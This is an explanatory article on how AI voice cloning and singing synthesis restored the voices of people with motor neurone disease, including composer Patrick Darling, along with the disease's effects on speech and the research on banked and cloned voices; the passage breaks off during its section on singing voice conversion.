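# How AI recreated the singing voice of Patrick Darling, a musician with motor neurone disease

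## Motor neurone disease and what it does to speech and singing

On 11 February 2026 Patrick Darling, a 32-year-old composer and former folk singer from Bristol, sat on a London stage with two members of his old band while a new song with his words played. Darling has motor neurone disease (MND), the British name for a group of diseases that destroy the nerve cells controlling muscles, and he can no longer sing. The song used a copy of his singing voice that software had created from recordings made before his diagnosis. ElevenLabs' *When Humanity Meets Technology* (2026) puts the audience at nearly 1,000. The Star's *AI helps musician sing again after he lost voice to disease* reports that his family was there and had not heard him sing since the illness took hold.

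ElevenLabs, which made the software and hosted the event, sells AI tools that generate speech and music and copy people's voices. It gives free access to people with permanent voice loss. Much of the public account of Darling's case comes from the company.

### The disease

Motor neurones carry the signals that make muscles move. Upper motor neurones run from the outer layer of the brain to the brainstem and spinal cord, and lower motor neurones run from there to the muscles. In motor neurone disease these cells die, and the muscles weaken, stiffen and waste. People can lose the ability to walk, use their hands, swallow, speak and eventually breathe, though sight, hearing and touch usually aren't affected. About half also have changes in thinking or behaviour, mostly mild, according to the MND Association, the main charity for the disease in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

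The most common form of motor neurone disease (MND) is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which damages both upper and lower motor neurones. Americans use "ALS" for the whole group of diseases, which is why much of the research on speech in MND uses that term.

Primary lateral sclerosis (PLS) affects only the upper motor neurones. It causes stiffness more than wasting, usually starts in the legs and may reach the speech muscles later. *Primary Lateral Sclerosis*, a 2024 overview, reports that PLS makes up 2–3% of MND cases, or up to 5% in some populations.

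The two forms differ most in how long people live with them. Life expectancy in ALS is usually two to five years from the first symptoms. *Progression and life expectancy in primary lateral sclerosis* (Lester, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) reports a median survival of 23.1 years from first symptoms, based on the records of 52 people with PLS at an Oxford clinic. The median age at death was 79.5, against 81.9 for comparable people in the general population. These patients lost just under two points a year on the 48-point scale neurologists use to score everyday function, and only a third of a point on the part covering speech and swallowing. The survival estimate rests on 14 deaths at a single centre, so the exact figure could change, but the gap from ALS is far too wide to be due to chance.

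ALS and PLS have very different prognoses, but a patient may wait years to learn which one they have. ALS can begin with upper motor neurone symptoms alone, and *Diagnostic Revision From Primary Lateral Sclerosis to Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (2026) notes that no test can reliably separate that kind of ALS from PLS in the early stages. Neurologists have to wait to see whether the lower motor neurones become involved. Of 69 people who had at some point been diagnosed with PLS at the Oxford clinic, 14 turned out to have ALS.

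A person's lifetime risk of MND is about 1 in 300, but few people are living with it at any one time because it kills quickly. The MND Association's *Key messages and core information* (2025) says that more than 5,000 adults in the UK have the disease, and that six people are diagnosed and six die each day. In *The Motor Neuron Disease Register for England, Wales, and Northern Ireland*, Biondi, Gray and colleagues (2026) report that the register listed 6,948 living people in April 2025, though this raw count may include duplicates or people whose deaths had not yet been recorded. In *Analysis of incidence of motor neuron disease in England 1998–2019*, Burchardt, Mei and colleagues (2022) found 5.69 new cases per 100,000 adults a year.

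Darling was diagnosed with MND at 29, while the median age at onset is 64. A third of people with MND die within a year of diagnosis and more than half within two. These figures look worse than the two to five years of survival usually given for ALS, partly because they are counted from diagnosis rather than from the first symptoms, and diagnosis can take up to a year (Pasqualucci, Angeletti and colleagues, 2025, *Management of Dysarthria in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*). There is no cure, and riluzole, the one drug in general use, extends life by months.

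### How many people lose their speech, and when

More than 80% of people with MND notice some change in their speech, which may be only slurring or a quieter voice. The 2011 review *Communication Support for People with ALS* reports that 80 to 95% of people with ALS reach a point where their natural speech no longer meets their daily needs, and that most of them eventually cannot speak at all. Pasqualucci and colleagues gave the same range in 2025.

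When this happens depends heavily on where the disease starts. In about a quarter of patients it begins in the muscles of speech and swallowing, which doctors call bulbar onset, after an old name for the lower brainstem. In the rest it usually begins in an arm or a leg. However, *To Treat or Not to Treat* (Whelan, Aldridge and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 80% of people whose disease starts in the limbs go on to develop bulbar symptoms.

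Published timelines for speech loss do not agree well. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*, another 2025 review, reports that natural speech is typically lost by the third year after the first symptoms. ALS News Today's *Speech and communication* cites a study in which people with bulbar onset became partly unintelligible at 32 months, while those with limb onset kept functional speech for 60 months. Because the two groups differ so much, an average across both is of little use to an individual patient.

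Speech slows first, while listeners can still understand nearly all of it. *Predicting Early Bulbar Decline in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (2015) puts the turning point at about 120 words a minute, below which intelligibility drops fast. Whelan and colleagues cite research in which people with ALS rated losing their speech as the most distressing part of the disease, ahead of both losing the ability to walk and knowing that they would die of it.

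### How the body makes a voice

A voice starts with breath. At rest, breathing out takes no effort because the stretched lungs spring back. In speech and singing, the breathing muscles draw in enough air for the coming phrase and also control how fast it flows out. The outgoing air builds pressure beneath the vocal folds, two bands of tissue that close across the airway in the larynx, or voice box.

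The pressure pushes the folds apart, they spring together again, and the cycle repeats a hundred or more times a second. Listeners hear the rate of this vibration as pitch. Stiffer folds and greater pressure from below both raise it. To sing a particular note, a singer has to get both right together, and *Respiratory kinematics and the regulation of subglottic pressure for phonation*, an imaging study of singers' breathing, calls control of that pressure essential for singing in tune.

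The larynx produces only a buzz. The throat, mouth and nose turn this buzz into vowels by strengthening some of its frequencies and damping others. The soft palate, at the back of the roof of the mouth, lifts to keep air out of the nose, and the tongue, lips and jaw shape the consonants. Pasqualucci and colleagues count more than 100 muscles in the whole process.

MND can weaken every part of this chain:

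| Part | Its job | What a listener hears as it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Diaphragm and other breathing muscles | Supply and meter the air | A soft voice, short phrases, more pauses |
| Muscles of the larynx | Close and tighten the vocal folds | Breathiness or hoarseness, a narrower range of pitch |
| Soft palate | Closes off the nose | A nasal sound |
| Tongue, lips and jaw | Shape vowels and consonants | Slow, slurred speech |

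In ALS the muscles are often stiff and limp at once, because damage to upper motor neurones causes stiffness and damage to lower ones causes slackness. The order in which speech muscles fail varies. Whelan and colleagues describe models in which articulation and the larynx are affected first, and the palate and breathing muscles later, but they also cite early studies in which the palate was among the first to weaken.

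Timbre is the quality of sound that lets a mother tell her son from her daughter when each sings "Happy Birthday" down the phone at the same pitch. It comes from the vocal folds and the shape of the throat and mouth. Pitch contour is the path a voice's pitch takes over time, including vibrato and notes slightly out of tune. If the son always slides up to the high note in the third line and lands a little flat, that slide is part of his pitch contour.

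### Why singing usually goes first

Singing uses the same parts of the body as speech but requires more precise control. A singer who is short of breath has to reach the end of the line, while a speaker can pause almost anywhere. Held notes reveal any unsteadiness in the breath or vocal folds, whereas few syllables in conversation last long enough for a tremor to show. Singers also have to stay in tune, although pitch in English speech can drift considerably without changing the words. In a fast folk song, the rhythm fixes when each consonant must be sung, so the singer cannot slow down to be understood.

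*Predicting Speech Intelligibility Decline in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (2016) followed 66 people with ALS and modelled how well listeners could understand them from five measures: lip and jaw speed, the number of syllable repetitions in a rapid-repetition task, air escaping through the nose, the highest pitch they could reach, and pauses. Together these accounted for 95.6% of the variation in intelligibility, and mouth movements contributed by far the most. Speech can thus stay understandable despite a fair amount of damage to breath and larynx that would impair singing. *Biomechanical Voice Parameters as Potential Biomarkers for Phenotype Differentiation* (2026) likewise cites reports of unsteady voices and poorer pitch control in people with ALS whose speech was still perfectly intelligible.

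All this is inferred from physiology and studies of speech, not from following singers through the disease, and there are exceptions. ALS Association's *Every Day is a Blessing* profiles Scott Breitenbach, a church-choir tenor with bulbar-onset ALS, who reports that he can still sing "much better than I can talk", although his range is shrinking. His doctors cannot explain it. The disease may have reached his tongue and lips well before it affected his larynx and breathing. Slurred consonants affect a hymn less than a conversation, because the vowels in a hymn are long and the congregation knows the words.

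Therapy is unlikely to restore speech or singing. Whelan and colleagues searched the literature from 1979 to 2025 for trials of speech exercises in ALS and found four, none with more than seven participants who had the disease. One, in Moscow, used breathing exercises, sustained vowels and songs. Participants attended and kept up with the programme, but the researchers ran no statistical tests on whether their voices improved. Clinical guidelines instead recommend ways to make the best use of remaining speech and, after that, other ways to communicate.

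### Talking by typing

Most of those other means involve writing. The person composes a message, and text-to-speech software reads it aloud in either a stock voice or one modelled on the user's own. People who can still use their hands type on a phone, tablet or keyboard. When that becomes too hard, they can use a single switch. The screen highlights letters or groups of letters in turn, and the user presses the switch when the right one is highlighted. With eye gaze, which requires no hands, a camera tracks where the user is looking on an on-screen keyboard, and the user selects a key by looking at it for a set time.

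All of these aids are slow. *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances*, a 2019 review, gives rates of 125–185 words a minute for natural speech, about 8–10 for eye gaze and around two for switch scanning. A ten-word sentence that takes four seconds to say therefore takes at least a minute by eye gaze and about five minutes by switch.

People who type with their eyes can be slower than the review's range for eye gaze. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes two men with ALS who could not speak or move their limbs and typed with their eyes every day. One typed about 4 words a minute in the laboratory, and the other averaged 8.1 over six months of ordinary conversation at home.

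The researchers then gave both men a system in which they typed only the first letter of each word. From "ishpitb" and the conversation so far, a language model would produce five suggestions, including "I saw him play in the bedroom". The first man's speed rose to about 6.5 words a minute and the second's to 10.4. These are real gains for people who have to stare for seconds to type each letter, though they come from only two users, and the second man's result is based on 27 phrases. A better model would suggest the right phrase more often, but the user would still have to read the suggestions and choose one.

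*It's Complicated* (2026), a paper on the design of AI-powered aids, warns that slow replies disrupt conversation and can lead the other person to think less of the user. In the Maclean's article *How AI Gave Me My Voice Back*, a writer who types to speak through a voice clone describes getting through a wedding well enough, with the vows and speech entered in advance. Ordinary conversation is harder because the discussion has often moved on by the time a reply is ready.

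Speed matters much less for a song, since a lyricist can take their time. Darling kept writing songs after he could no longer sing them. But text-to-speech software chooses a pitch contour that suits a spoken sentence, and typed lyrics don't specify the tune, so even a speaking voice with exactly the right timbre will only recite them.

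## Keeping a speaking voice, from recorded phrases to AI clones

For decades, people who typed to speak had to use a stranger's voice. The simplest remedy is message banking, in which someone records whole phrases while they can still speak and stores them on a communication aid to play back later. The American muscular dystrophy charity MDA suggests choosing phrases that carry feeling, such as "I love you" for the family, along with catchphrases and a laugh. These are real recordings, so the timing and warmth are the speaker's own, but they can't be used to say something the person didn't record.

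### Banking a whole voice

In voice banking, people read out a list of set sentences that together contain the sounds of the language in many combinations, and software uses the recordings to build a voice that can speak any typed text. An NHS leaflet, The Walton Centre's *Motor Neurone Disease*, gives the usual requirement as 600 to 3,500 sentences. Recording them takes at least six to eight hours, normally spread over weeks or months, and longer for anyone who needs frequent breaks. It therefore takes longest for people with weak breathing, who often have the least time to do it.

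The results tended to sound flat. Some providers cut the recordings into fragments shorter than a word and spliced them together to match the typed text. The fragments kept the person's timbre, but listeners could often hear the joins, and a vowel from the middle of one sentence might have the wrong pitch for the end of another. Other providers fitted a statistical model to the recordings and generated new speech from it. This removed the joins, but averaging many examples of each sound also reduced the rises and falls that make speech lively. The scripts were also a problem, since few people sound like themselves while reading hundreds of unrelated sentences at a steady pace. Simon Poole of Smartbox, a British company that supplies communication aids, describes the older voices as "very flat and monotone" in AFP's *AI helps UK woman rediscover lost voice after 25 years* (2025).

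A few people could skip the script because their work had already left recordings of their voices. In 2010 the Scottish company CereProc used hours of broadcast-quality recordings to build a voice for the American film critic Roger Ebert, who had lost his speech to cancer. *Making my voice and owning its future* quotes Ebert, who was pleased that "it knew exactly how I said 'I'". A project called Revoice did much the same in 2018 for Pat Quinn, a co-founder of the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge, as Mukherjee reported in *This Tech Gave the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge's Co-Founder His Own Voice* (2018). But very few people with ALS have large amounts of healthy speech on record, which *Voice Conversion for Persons with Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (2020) gives as a main obstacle to building personal voices.

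For everyone else, the script became shorter, because developers stopped building each voice from scratch and began adjusting models they had already trained on other speakers. *I Will Always Be Me*, launched in February 2022, is an e-book written from the point of view of someone with MND. The person reads it aloud, ideally to family and friends, and SpeakUnique, a company that grew out of the University of Edinburgh, turns the recording into a voice. According to *New developments in Voice Banking for those with MND*, from the Irish MND charity IMNDA, reading it takes less than half an hour and costs patients in the UK nothing, because charities pay. Apple later built a similar service, Personal Voice, into its phones, with a script that takes about 15 minutes.

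More than 700 people had used the book by November 2023, when a character with MND read it in the television soap *Coronation Street*, according to the MND Association (2023). Six people a day are diagnosed with MND in the UK, or about 3,800 over those 21 months. The book therefore reached a minority of them at best, though some of the others will have used a different service.

### Starting too late

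Voice banking copies a voice as it is on the day of recording, including any slur. Ian Barry, an Australian film and television director, has primary lateral sclerosis, the slow form of MND. His wife and daughter noticed a slur in 2008, his neurologists settled on the diagnosis in late 2015, and he first heard about voice banking in 2024. In *Banking on My Voice* (2025), written with his speech pathologist, El-Wahsh, Barry recounts recording 50 set phrases and a few of his own. The software produced a voice as slow and blurred as his speech had become. Listening to it made the loss worse, and he wondered whether to carry on.

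Barry had far more time than most people with MND but still missed the chance, partly, he writes, because he was in denial. Others act as soon as they notice a change in their voice, but by then it is too late to keep that change out of the recording. Mike Willis, a consultant from near Cambridge who used to give presentations for a living, was shocked by his voice when he played back a video message in 2022. He banked it immediately, but in the MND Association's *Meet Mike* (2026) he reports that the synthetic voice "wasn't that great".

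*Voice banking*, guidance from the professional body for British speech therapists (RCSLT), therefore recommends that clinics accept people who have no trouble speaking and may not yet have a formal diagnosis. Clinics usually consider communication aids later than this. Pasqualucci and colleagues advise introducing them once speech falls below 100 words a minute, which is reasonable for the aids. But intelligibility is usually dropping fast by then, so a therapist who first mentions banking at that stage has waited too long. It may already be too late at diagnosis for the quarter of patients whose disease begins in the speech muscles.

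Some companies offer to repair a damaged voice. A price list from East Kent Hospitals, an NHS trust, shows that SpeakUnique charges £175 for an ordinary banked voice, which suits people with little or no slurring, and £250 for a repaired one, which suits those with mild to moderate slurring. For £300, people with severe slurring or no speech can have a voice blended from donors' recordings and any surviving audio of their own.

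*Can we reconstruct a dysarthric voice with the large speech model Parler* (Sanchez and King, 2025) describes how early voice repair worked. Engineers built one model of the patient's voice and another of an average voice with a similar accent, then replaced the damaged parts of the patient's model with the matching parts of the average one. At first, speech therapists had to choose which parts to replace. This is hard because a recording doesn't show which features of a person's speech come from the disease. Slow speech, for example, may be a symptom or a lifelong habit.

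### How a clone works

Cloning avoids the problem if the person has a recording from before the illness, whatever its original purpose. Barry used a short clip from an old interview, and Willis used videos of his presentations. Neither had to read a script, and both got a voice they recognised as their own.

Long before the patient is involved, developers train a model on transcribed recordings of thousands of speakers. In a typical design, the model receives the text of a sentence and a sample of someone's voice, and generates audio of that person saying the sentence. A program measures how much this audio differs from the real recording and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the difference. After millions of rounds, the model can turn text into speech with plausible intonation, adapting both the sounds and the intonation to the voice in the sample.

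To copy a new voice, the software first turns a sample of it into a speaker embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A separate network usually computes this list. Developers train that network on pairs of clips to produce similar lists for the same speaker and dissimilar lists for different speakers, whatever words they say. The list therefore captures what stays fairly constant in a voice, such as its timbre, usual pitch and part of its accent.

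The user then types some text. The model generates audio from the text, using the embedding throughout the calculation to shape the sound. "The kettle's on" may sound like a grandmother from Glasgow with one embedding and like her grandson with another. The model itself stays the same, so one copy can produce any number of voices. Engineers call this zero-shot cloning because the model isn't trained on the new speaker.

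Many recent systems take the voice from the clip itself, which keeps more detail than an embedding. *A Multilingual Framework for Dysarthria* (2025) describes a design that converts the clip into tokens, short codes that each represent a brief stretch of sound. A language model receives these tokens together with the text and produces more tokens in the same voice, which a decoder turns back into audio.

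*The tongue may not move, but the voice will* (Dange, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of such a process for patients in Bengaluru who were about to lose half or more of the tongue to cancer. Each patient talked about daily life into a phone for 30 to 60 seconds in a sound-treated room. The researchers filtered out frequencies below 80 hertz and above 8,000 hertz, reduced the background noise and kept 10 to 12 seconds. They gave an open-source model this clip, its transcript and new text, and the model generated speech from the new text in the patient's voice. The model ran offline on an ordinary processor. Even with the sound-treated room, the researchers rejected the recordings of 8 of the 34 patients as too poor to use.

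They also used speaker embeddings to measure how close the clones came. If a and b are the embeddings of the real voice and the clone, the standard measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A score of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Three networks for computing embeddings gave the clones average scores of 0.933, 0.969 and 0.806. One patient's clone scored 0.958 on one network and 0.500 on another, so a raw score means little by itself. The researchers compared each clone's score with the similarity between clips of the same patient and between clips of different patients. Most clones scored within the range for the same patient and above the range for different patients.

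Instead of only supplying a sample, developers can fine-tune the model by training it further on one person's recordings. This usually takes at least half an hour of audio, but the model can learn habits that seldom show in a few seconds, such as how someone ends a question or where they pause for effect. It also picks up room echo or the sound of a cold from the recordings. ElevenLabs sells "instant" clones made from a sample of a minute or two, and "professional" clones made by training on at least half an hour of audio.

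ElevenLabs has not published the design of its models, the recordings it trained them on, how it represents a speaker, or what changes when it trains a professional clone. Its products probably resemble the published systems, since they take the same inputs and produce the same kind of output, but outsiders cannot check this.

### Cloning speech that has already changed

People with no old recordings have to clone the voice they have now. The speaker embedding then captures the effects of the illness along with the characteristics of the person's own voice. Researchers have even used speaker embeddings to detect voice disorders.

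Sanchez and King fine-tuned a model that generates speech from a written description of the voice. They used about 23 hours of speech from 22 people with ALS or cerebral palsy, and about the same amount from 22 healthy audiobook readers. They could then ask for a particular patient's voice with "extremely good intelligibility". Some of the results sounded like the patient and were clearer than the patient's real speech, though never fully healthy. But the voice changed from one sentence to the next even when the description stayed the same, which would make it unusable in conversation. The two researchers judged the results by listening to them themselves, so these are first impressions rather than measurements.

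A year later, *An Evaluation Framework for Text-to-Speech Voice Reconstruction* (Sanchez, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test involving 193 people with disordered speech, 17 of them with ALS. The researchers gave 17 zero-shot cloning systems one recorded sentence from each person and had every system speak a different sentence. Listeners heard four versions at a time and picked the best and the worst. One group of 46 judged only how easy each version was to understand. Another 47 judged how well each version matched the way they imagined the person had sounded before the illness, and also considered clarity.

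Most of the systems produced speech that was easier to understand than the patients' own recordings, but 11 of the 17 did worse than the unaltered recordings at matching the person's voice. OpenVoice came third for clarity and last for matching the person, which suggests that it gave people a clear voice that wasn't theirs. For those with the most disordered speech, only two systems did better than the recordings. Only five people in that group had ALS, and the researchers tested only systems whose developers had released the models, which leaves out ElevenLabs.

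In *Exploring Dysphonic Artificial Intelligence Voice Cloning for Speech Intelligibility in Noise*, Bottalico, Nudelman and colleagues (2026) also found that cloning moved voices towards ordinary speech. Their clones of people with voice disorders did not reproduce the speakers' reduced intelligibility. Barry's old voice-banking software had copied his slur, whereas these newer models tend to clean a voice up. This helps someone who mainly wants to be understood, but it can also remove parts of the voice that a family would miss, so a recording from before the illness is still a much better source.

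### Jules Rodriguez and Sarah Ezekiel

When his voice began to weaken, Jules Rodriguez, an American with ALS, recorded it using traditional voice banking, but found the result unnatural. In June 2024 he used ElevenLabs' software to clone his earlier voice from old recordings. His wife cried when she heard it, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює голоси людей, які більше не можуть говорити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Science News* podcast.

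Rodriguez then had to decide whether to have a tracheostomy, in which surgeons open the windpipe and insert a tube, often so that a machine can support breathing. He would lose his natural speech completely, and at first he refused. His health worsened sharply that summer, he changed his mind, and surgeons operated on 1 October 2024. His wife says the clone was one of several things that helped him consider the operation, because he could imagine still talking to his family afterwards. In November he performed stand-up at a local comedy club, which he had long wanted to do but had thought was out of reach. He types with his eyes and can add written instructions to make the voice laugh, whisper or change its tone.

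The head of Bridging Voice, an American charity that helps people with ALS use communication technology, told *Science News* that other patients had also reconsidered medical decisions after receiving a clone. If this happens often, it matters more than any gain in comfort, because the decision can be about whether to go on living with a ventilator. So far the evidence comes from the recollections of people who arrange the clones. The effect would be hard to isolate. Rodriguez, for example, became seriously ill between receiving his clone and agreeing to surgery.

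Sarah Ezekiel, an artist from north London, had far less to work with. Doctors diagnosed her with MND at 34, while she was pregnant with her second child, and she lost her speech to the disease. For most of the next 25 years she used a computer voice that sounded nothing like her, and her children grew up without knowing how she had spoken. Poole asked her for an hour of audio. In 2025 she could find only eight muffled seconds, on a home video from the 1990s with a television on in the background. He told AFP that his "heart sank".

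Poole used one ElevenLabs tool to isolate Ezekiel's voice from the clip. A second tool, trained on real voices, filled in what was missing and produced the finished voice. Ezekiel wrote back that she had nearly cried. She had played it to a friend who knew her before she lost her speech, and the friend felt it was like having her old voice back. The new voice has her London accent and a slight lisp that she used to hate.

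Eight seconds of ordinary speech contains about 17 to 25 words. English has about 44 speech sounds, and a passage that short will almost certainly lack several of them, such as the consonant in the middle of "measure". It is also too short to include most of the combinations in which sounds run together, or to capture how the speaker asks a question, jokes, whispers and argues. Muffling weakens the high frequencies that distinguish "s" from "f", and any tool that removes the sound of a television will probably remove some of the voice too.

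The model has to supply all this from the other people in its training data. If Ezekiel never says a certain vowel in the clip, the model can base it on speakers with similar voices and accents, and it can give a question their usual intonation. The result may be very close, but the clip doesn't include how she teases a child or loses her temper, so the clone can only produce a likely version of that. The lisp is more encouraging. It most likely came from the recording, because an average London voice doesn't have one.

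Nobody can measure how accurate Ezekiel's clone is, since there is no other recording to compare it with. Ezekiel and people who knew her are judging it from memories at least two decades old. Their judgement may be the right test for her purposes, but it is weaker evidence that eight seconds would be enough for someone else, particularly as a reporter is more likely to hear about a clip that worked than about one that didn't.

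### What researchers have measured

No published controlled trial has compared cloned voices with banked or stock voices in people with MND and tracked their outcomes. The case that cloned voices help rests on patients' accounts, listening tests and studies of people with other conditions.

Barry and El-Wahsh's paper is peer-reviewed but describes only one man. His banked voice had disappointed him, but the clone lifted his spirits, and he rarely thinks of it as synthetic. He says it does not fully capture the emotional nuances of natural speech. It can also misread abbreviations, so he has to edit a speech for the software before giving it. His paper gives a good idea of what a clone can mean to someone, but not of how many people would feel the same.

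Dange and colleagues surveyed a larger group. At the first follow-up after surgery, the 26 cancer patients whose recordings were good enough, and their relatives, heard the clones and scored 18 statements from 1 to 5. Both groups gave their highest ratings for recognising the voice as the patient's and for trusting it to speak for them. They gave lower ratings for how natural it sounded and how it felt to hear it. The researchers wrote the questionnaire and have not validated it. The patients rated samples and had not used the voice in daily life. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether a clone helps anyone communicate.

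Clones may be easier to understand than the voices they copy. Patti Adank and Han Wang compared ten human voices with ElevenLabs clones of the same speakers and found the clones up to 13.4% more intelligible in background noise, according to the language-industry site Slator. AIP Publishing, whose journal published the study in April 2026, reports that the clones did better in every case. More than 100 acoustic measurements did not explain why. Adank now plans to look for the cause by adapting an open-source cloning system, because ElevenLabs' model can't be examined in that way.

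The clones' advantage in noise could help someone ordering lunch in a crowded café. But Adank and Wang compared clones with the human voices they were made from, not with the stock voice already on the device, which is the comparison that matters to a person with MND. Stock voices are also synthetic and may share whatever makes the clones clear.

Older research on voice banking doesn't settle the matter either. *Voice banking for individuals living with MND* (Judge and Hayton, 2022) examined 2018 and 2019 records from neurological services in Sheffield to see who used communication aids, who was offered voice banking and who used synthetic speech. Such records can help a clinic improve its service, but they can't show whether a personal voice made life better, because people who bank their voices differ from those who don't in motivation and probably in how fast their disease is progressing.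 For the claim that a personal voice strengthens a user's sense of self, Sanchez and King cite a 2004 study of people with MND and their conversation partners, which predates Rodriguez's clone by twenty years.

Researchers could run a trial in which people used a stock voice and a clone for a month each, and record how much they talked, how often others misunderstood them and how they rated their quality of life. The order would have to be random because the disease would progress during those two months. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to accept that many people with MND strongly prefer their own voice, because they say so consistently and are the best judges of what they prefer. It is still unknown whether they talk more as a result, or feel less isolated a year later.

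Gabi Leibowitz of ElevenLabs has acknowledged that voice cloning does not make communication much faster. It changes only how the words sound once they are typed, and for someone who types with their eyes, nearly all the delay is in the typing. Barry finds the voice good enough that it is easy to forget the keyboard, until a conversation becomes spontaneous or emotional and he has to stop and type.

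## How software came to sing in a particular person's voice

A voice clone can recite lyrics from typed words and a sample of the voice. To sing them, it also needs a pitch for every syllable and a length for every note. The word "love" takes about a third of a second to say, but a songwriter may stretch it to three seconds. The software then has to sustain the vowel, keeping it in tune, making it waver as the singer's voice does and fading it as the breath runs out.

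Recordings of speech give software little information about how a person sings. People talk in a small part of their range, seldom hold a vowel and rarely use vibrato. The voice also changes with pitch. A singer's low notes may be breathy and the high ones bright, and an interview with the same person may contain neither sound. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone-Can-Sing*, point out that one person's timbre can differ a good deal between speech and song.

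They tested how much this matters by giving their software short samples of 50 voices, some speaking and some singing. Listeners rated from 1 to 5 how closely the new singing matched the voice in the sample. For the model that sang from a musical score, the average rating was 3.50 with speech samples and 3.84 with sung ones. Sung samples also rated higher with two other models, but by less. Some of the difference may be because listeners found it harder to compare singing with speech.

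### How small the differences are

Music software numbers the notes of the keyboard, adding one for each semitone, the step from one key to the next. The A above middle C, called A4, is number 69 and vibrates 440 times a second, or 440 hertz (Hz). The frequency of any note number n is

f = 440 × 2^((n − 69)/12)

Adding 12 to n doubles the frequency, which is an octave. Musicians divide each semitone into 100 cents, so someone who sings A4 30 cents sharp is singing note 69.3:

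f = 440 × 2^(0.3/12) ≈ 447.7 Hz

This is only 7.7 Hz, or 1.7%, above the written note, and less than a third of the way to the next key on a piano, but many listeners would hear a held note that sharp as slightly out of tune against a guitar. If a singer is that sharp at the top of every chorus, people who know her records hear it as the way she sings. A model that moves every note to its exact frequency removes this habit, and one that adds 30-cent errors at random just sounds like a worse singer. Vibrato is similarly small, typically varying the pitch by about half a semitone on either side of the note, five to seven times a second.

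Researchers' measures of pitch can be too coarse to catch any of this. *SoulX-Singer* (Qian, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a moment of singing as wrong only if its pitch is more than 20% away from the original. For A4 the upper limit is 528 Hz, so a model could sing the C three semitones higher, at 523 Hz, and still pass. A good score shows that a model roughly follows the tune, but not whether a singer's family would recognise the way it moves between notes.

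Three main methods can supply what a speaking clone lacks. They differ in who decides the melody and who decides the phrasing. Phrasing means the timing, slides, breaths and changes of loudness that turn written notes into a performance.

| Method | What the user supplies | Who decides the melody | Who decides the phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singing voice synthesis | Lyrics, a score and a sample of the voice | The composer | Mostly the software |
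| Singing voice conversion | A recording of another singer and samples of the voice | The composer, as the other singer performs it | The other singer |
| Music generator | Lyrics and a description of the music, sometimes with a sample of the voice | The software | The software |

### Singing from a score

Singing voice synthesis produces a vocal from lyrics and written notes. Vocaloid, which Yamaha launched in 2004, joined up short sounds that a singer had recorded in a studio, as some older banked voices did with speech. It also shifted each sound to the right pitch and stretched it to fit its note. Its best-known voice belongs to Hatsune Miku, a cartoon pop star. Users could adjust details such as vibrato by hand, so a patient user could produce an expressive performance. But the method could only reproduce the voice of someone who had completed the studio sessions while still able to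 sing.

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Singers*, trace the field from these joined samples, through statistical models, to today's neural networks. A typical network-based system works in five steps:

1. It turns the lyrics into speech sounds and pairs each one with the pitch and length of its note.
2. It stretches the sequence so that each sound fills its time. In a three-second "love", the vowel gets nearly all of it.
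3. It predicts a pitch contour, adding slides and vibrato to the written notes.
4. It generates a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, using a speaker embedding to set the timbre.
5. A second program, called a vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound.

The fourth step is difficult because there are many good ways to sing the same score. Early networks tended towards an average of them, which blurred the fine detail. DiffSinger, a system from 2022, reduced the blurring with diffusion, a method that image generators also use. During training, developers add random noise to spectrograms of real singing, and the network learns to remove it in small steps. To produce a new vocal, the network starts with pure noise and repeats these steps, guided by the score, until a clean spectrogram is left. Each run produces one performance instead of an average, so more of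 the detail survives. Some newer systems use flow matching, a related method that is faster and more stable.

DiffSinger could sing only in voices from its training data. Software must train on far more singing to copy a new voice from a short sample, and recordings with matching scores are scarce. Qian and colleagues therefore used ordinary songs. Their software removed the instruments, backing harmonies and echo, then transcribed the remaining words and notes. This gave them more than 42,000 hours of singing, nearly all in Mandarin or English. Earlier projects had a few thousand hours at most.

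Their model can sing new words from a score or to the pitch contour of an existing recording. Using the recorded contour made the pitch more accurate but the words less clear than using a score. When the researchers rewrote the lyrics of the test songs, the singing from systems that followed a recorded melody became harder to understand, because the original singer's slides and dips in pitch had suited the original words. A songwriter with new lyrics for an old tune may therefore do better with a score, even though a recording contains more of a real performance.

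Some people who have lost their voices have no recordings of themselves singing. Dai and colleagues designed their system for this situation, so it needs only five seconds of a person's speech. They trained it on 62 hours of singing from 50 singers and 585 hours of speech from 2,456 speakers. Listeners rated the quality of its singing 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.43 for real singers. They rated its likeness to the intended voice 3.78, compared with 4.08 for two recordings of the same real singer and 3.01 for recordings of two different people. The system's likeness score was therefore nearly three-quarters of the way from the different-person score to the same-singer score.

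The researchers set out to copy only timbre from five seconds of speech. The phrasing came from a model of how singers in general perform a score, so a family might recognise the voice at once but still miss the way its owner stressed certain words. The system also moved each tune to within an octave of the speaking voice. This improved the likeness but could make a song sound unnaturally low, since many people sing well above their speaking pitch.

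### Borrowing another singer's performance

In singing voice conversion, someone else sings the song and the software changes whose voice it sounds like, so the software doesn't have to invent the phrasing. It extracts the pitch contour from this guide vocal, often the loudness, and a stream of numbers describing which speech sounds occur and when. It also takes a speaker embedding from recordings of the target, the person whose voice it is copying. A model then generates new singing from all of these. The new singing largely keeps the guide singer's timing, slides and vibrato, but the timbre changes.

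Separating the words from the voice that sang them is hard. *REF-VC* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual trade-off. Features from speech-recognition software cope well with noise but lose much of the expression. Richer features keep the expression but are more sensitive to noise and retain some of the guide singer's timbre.

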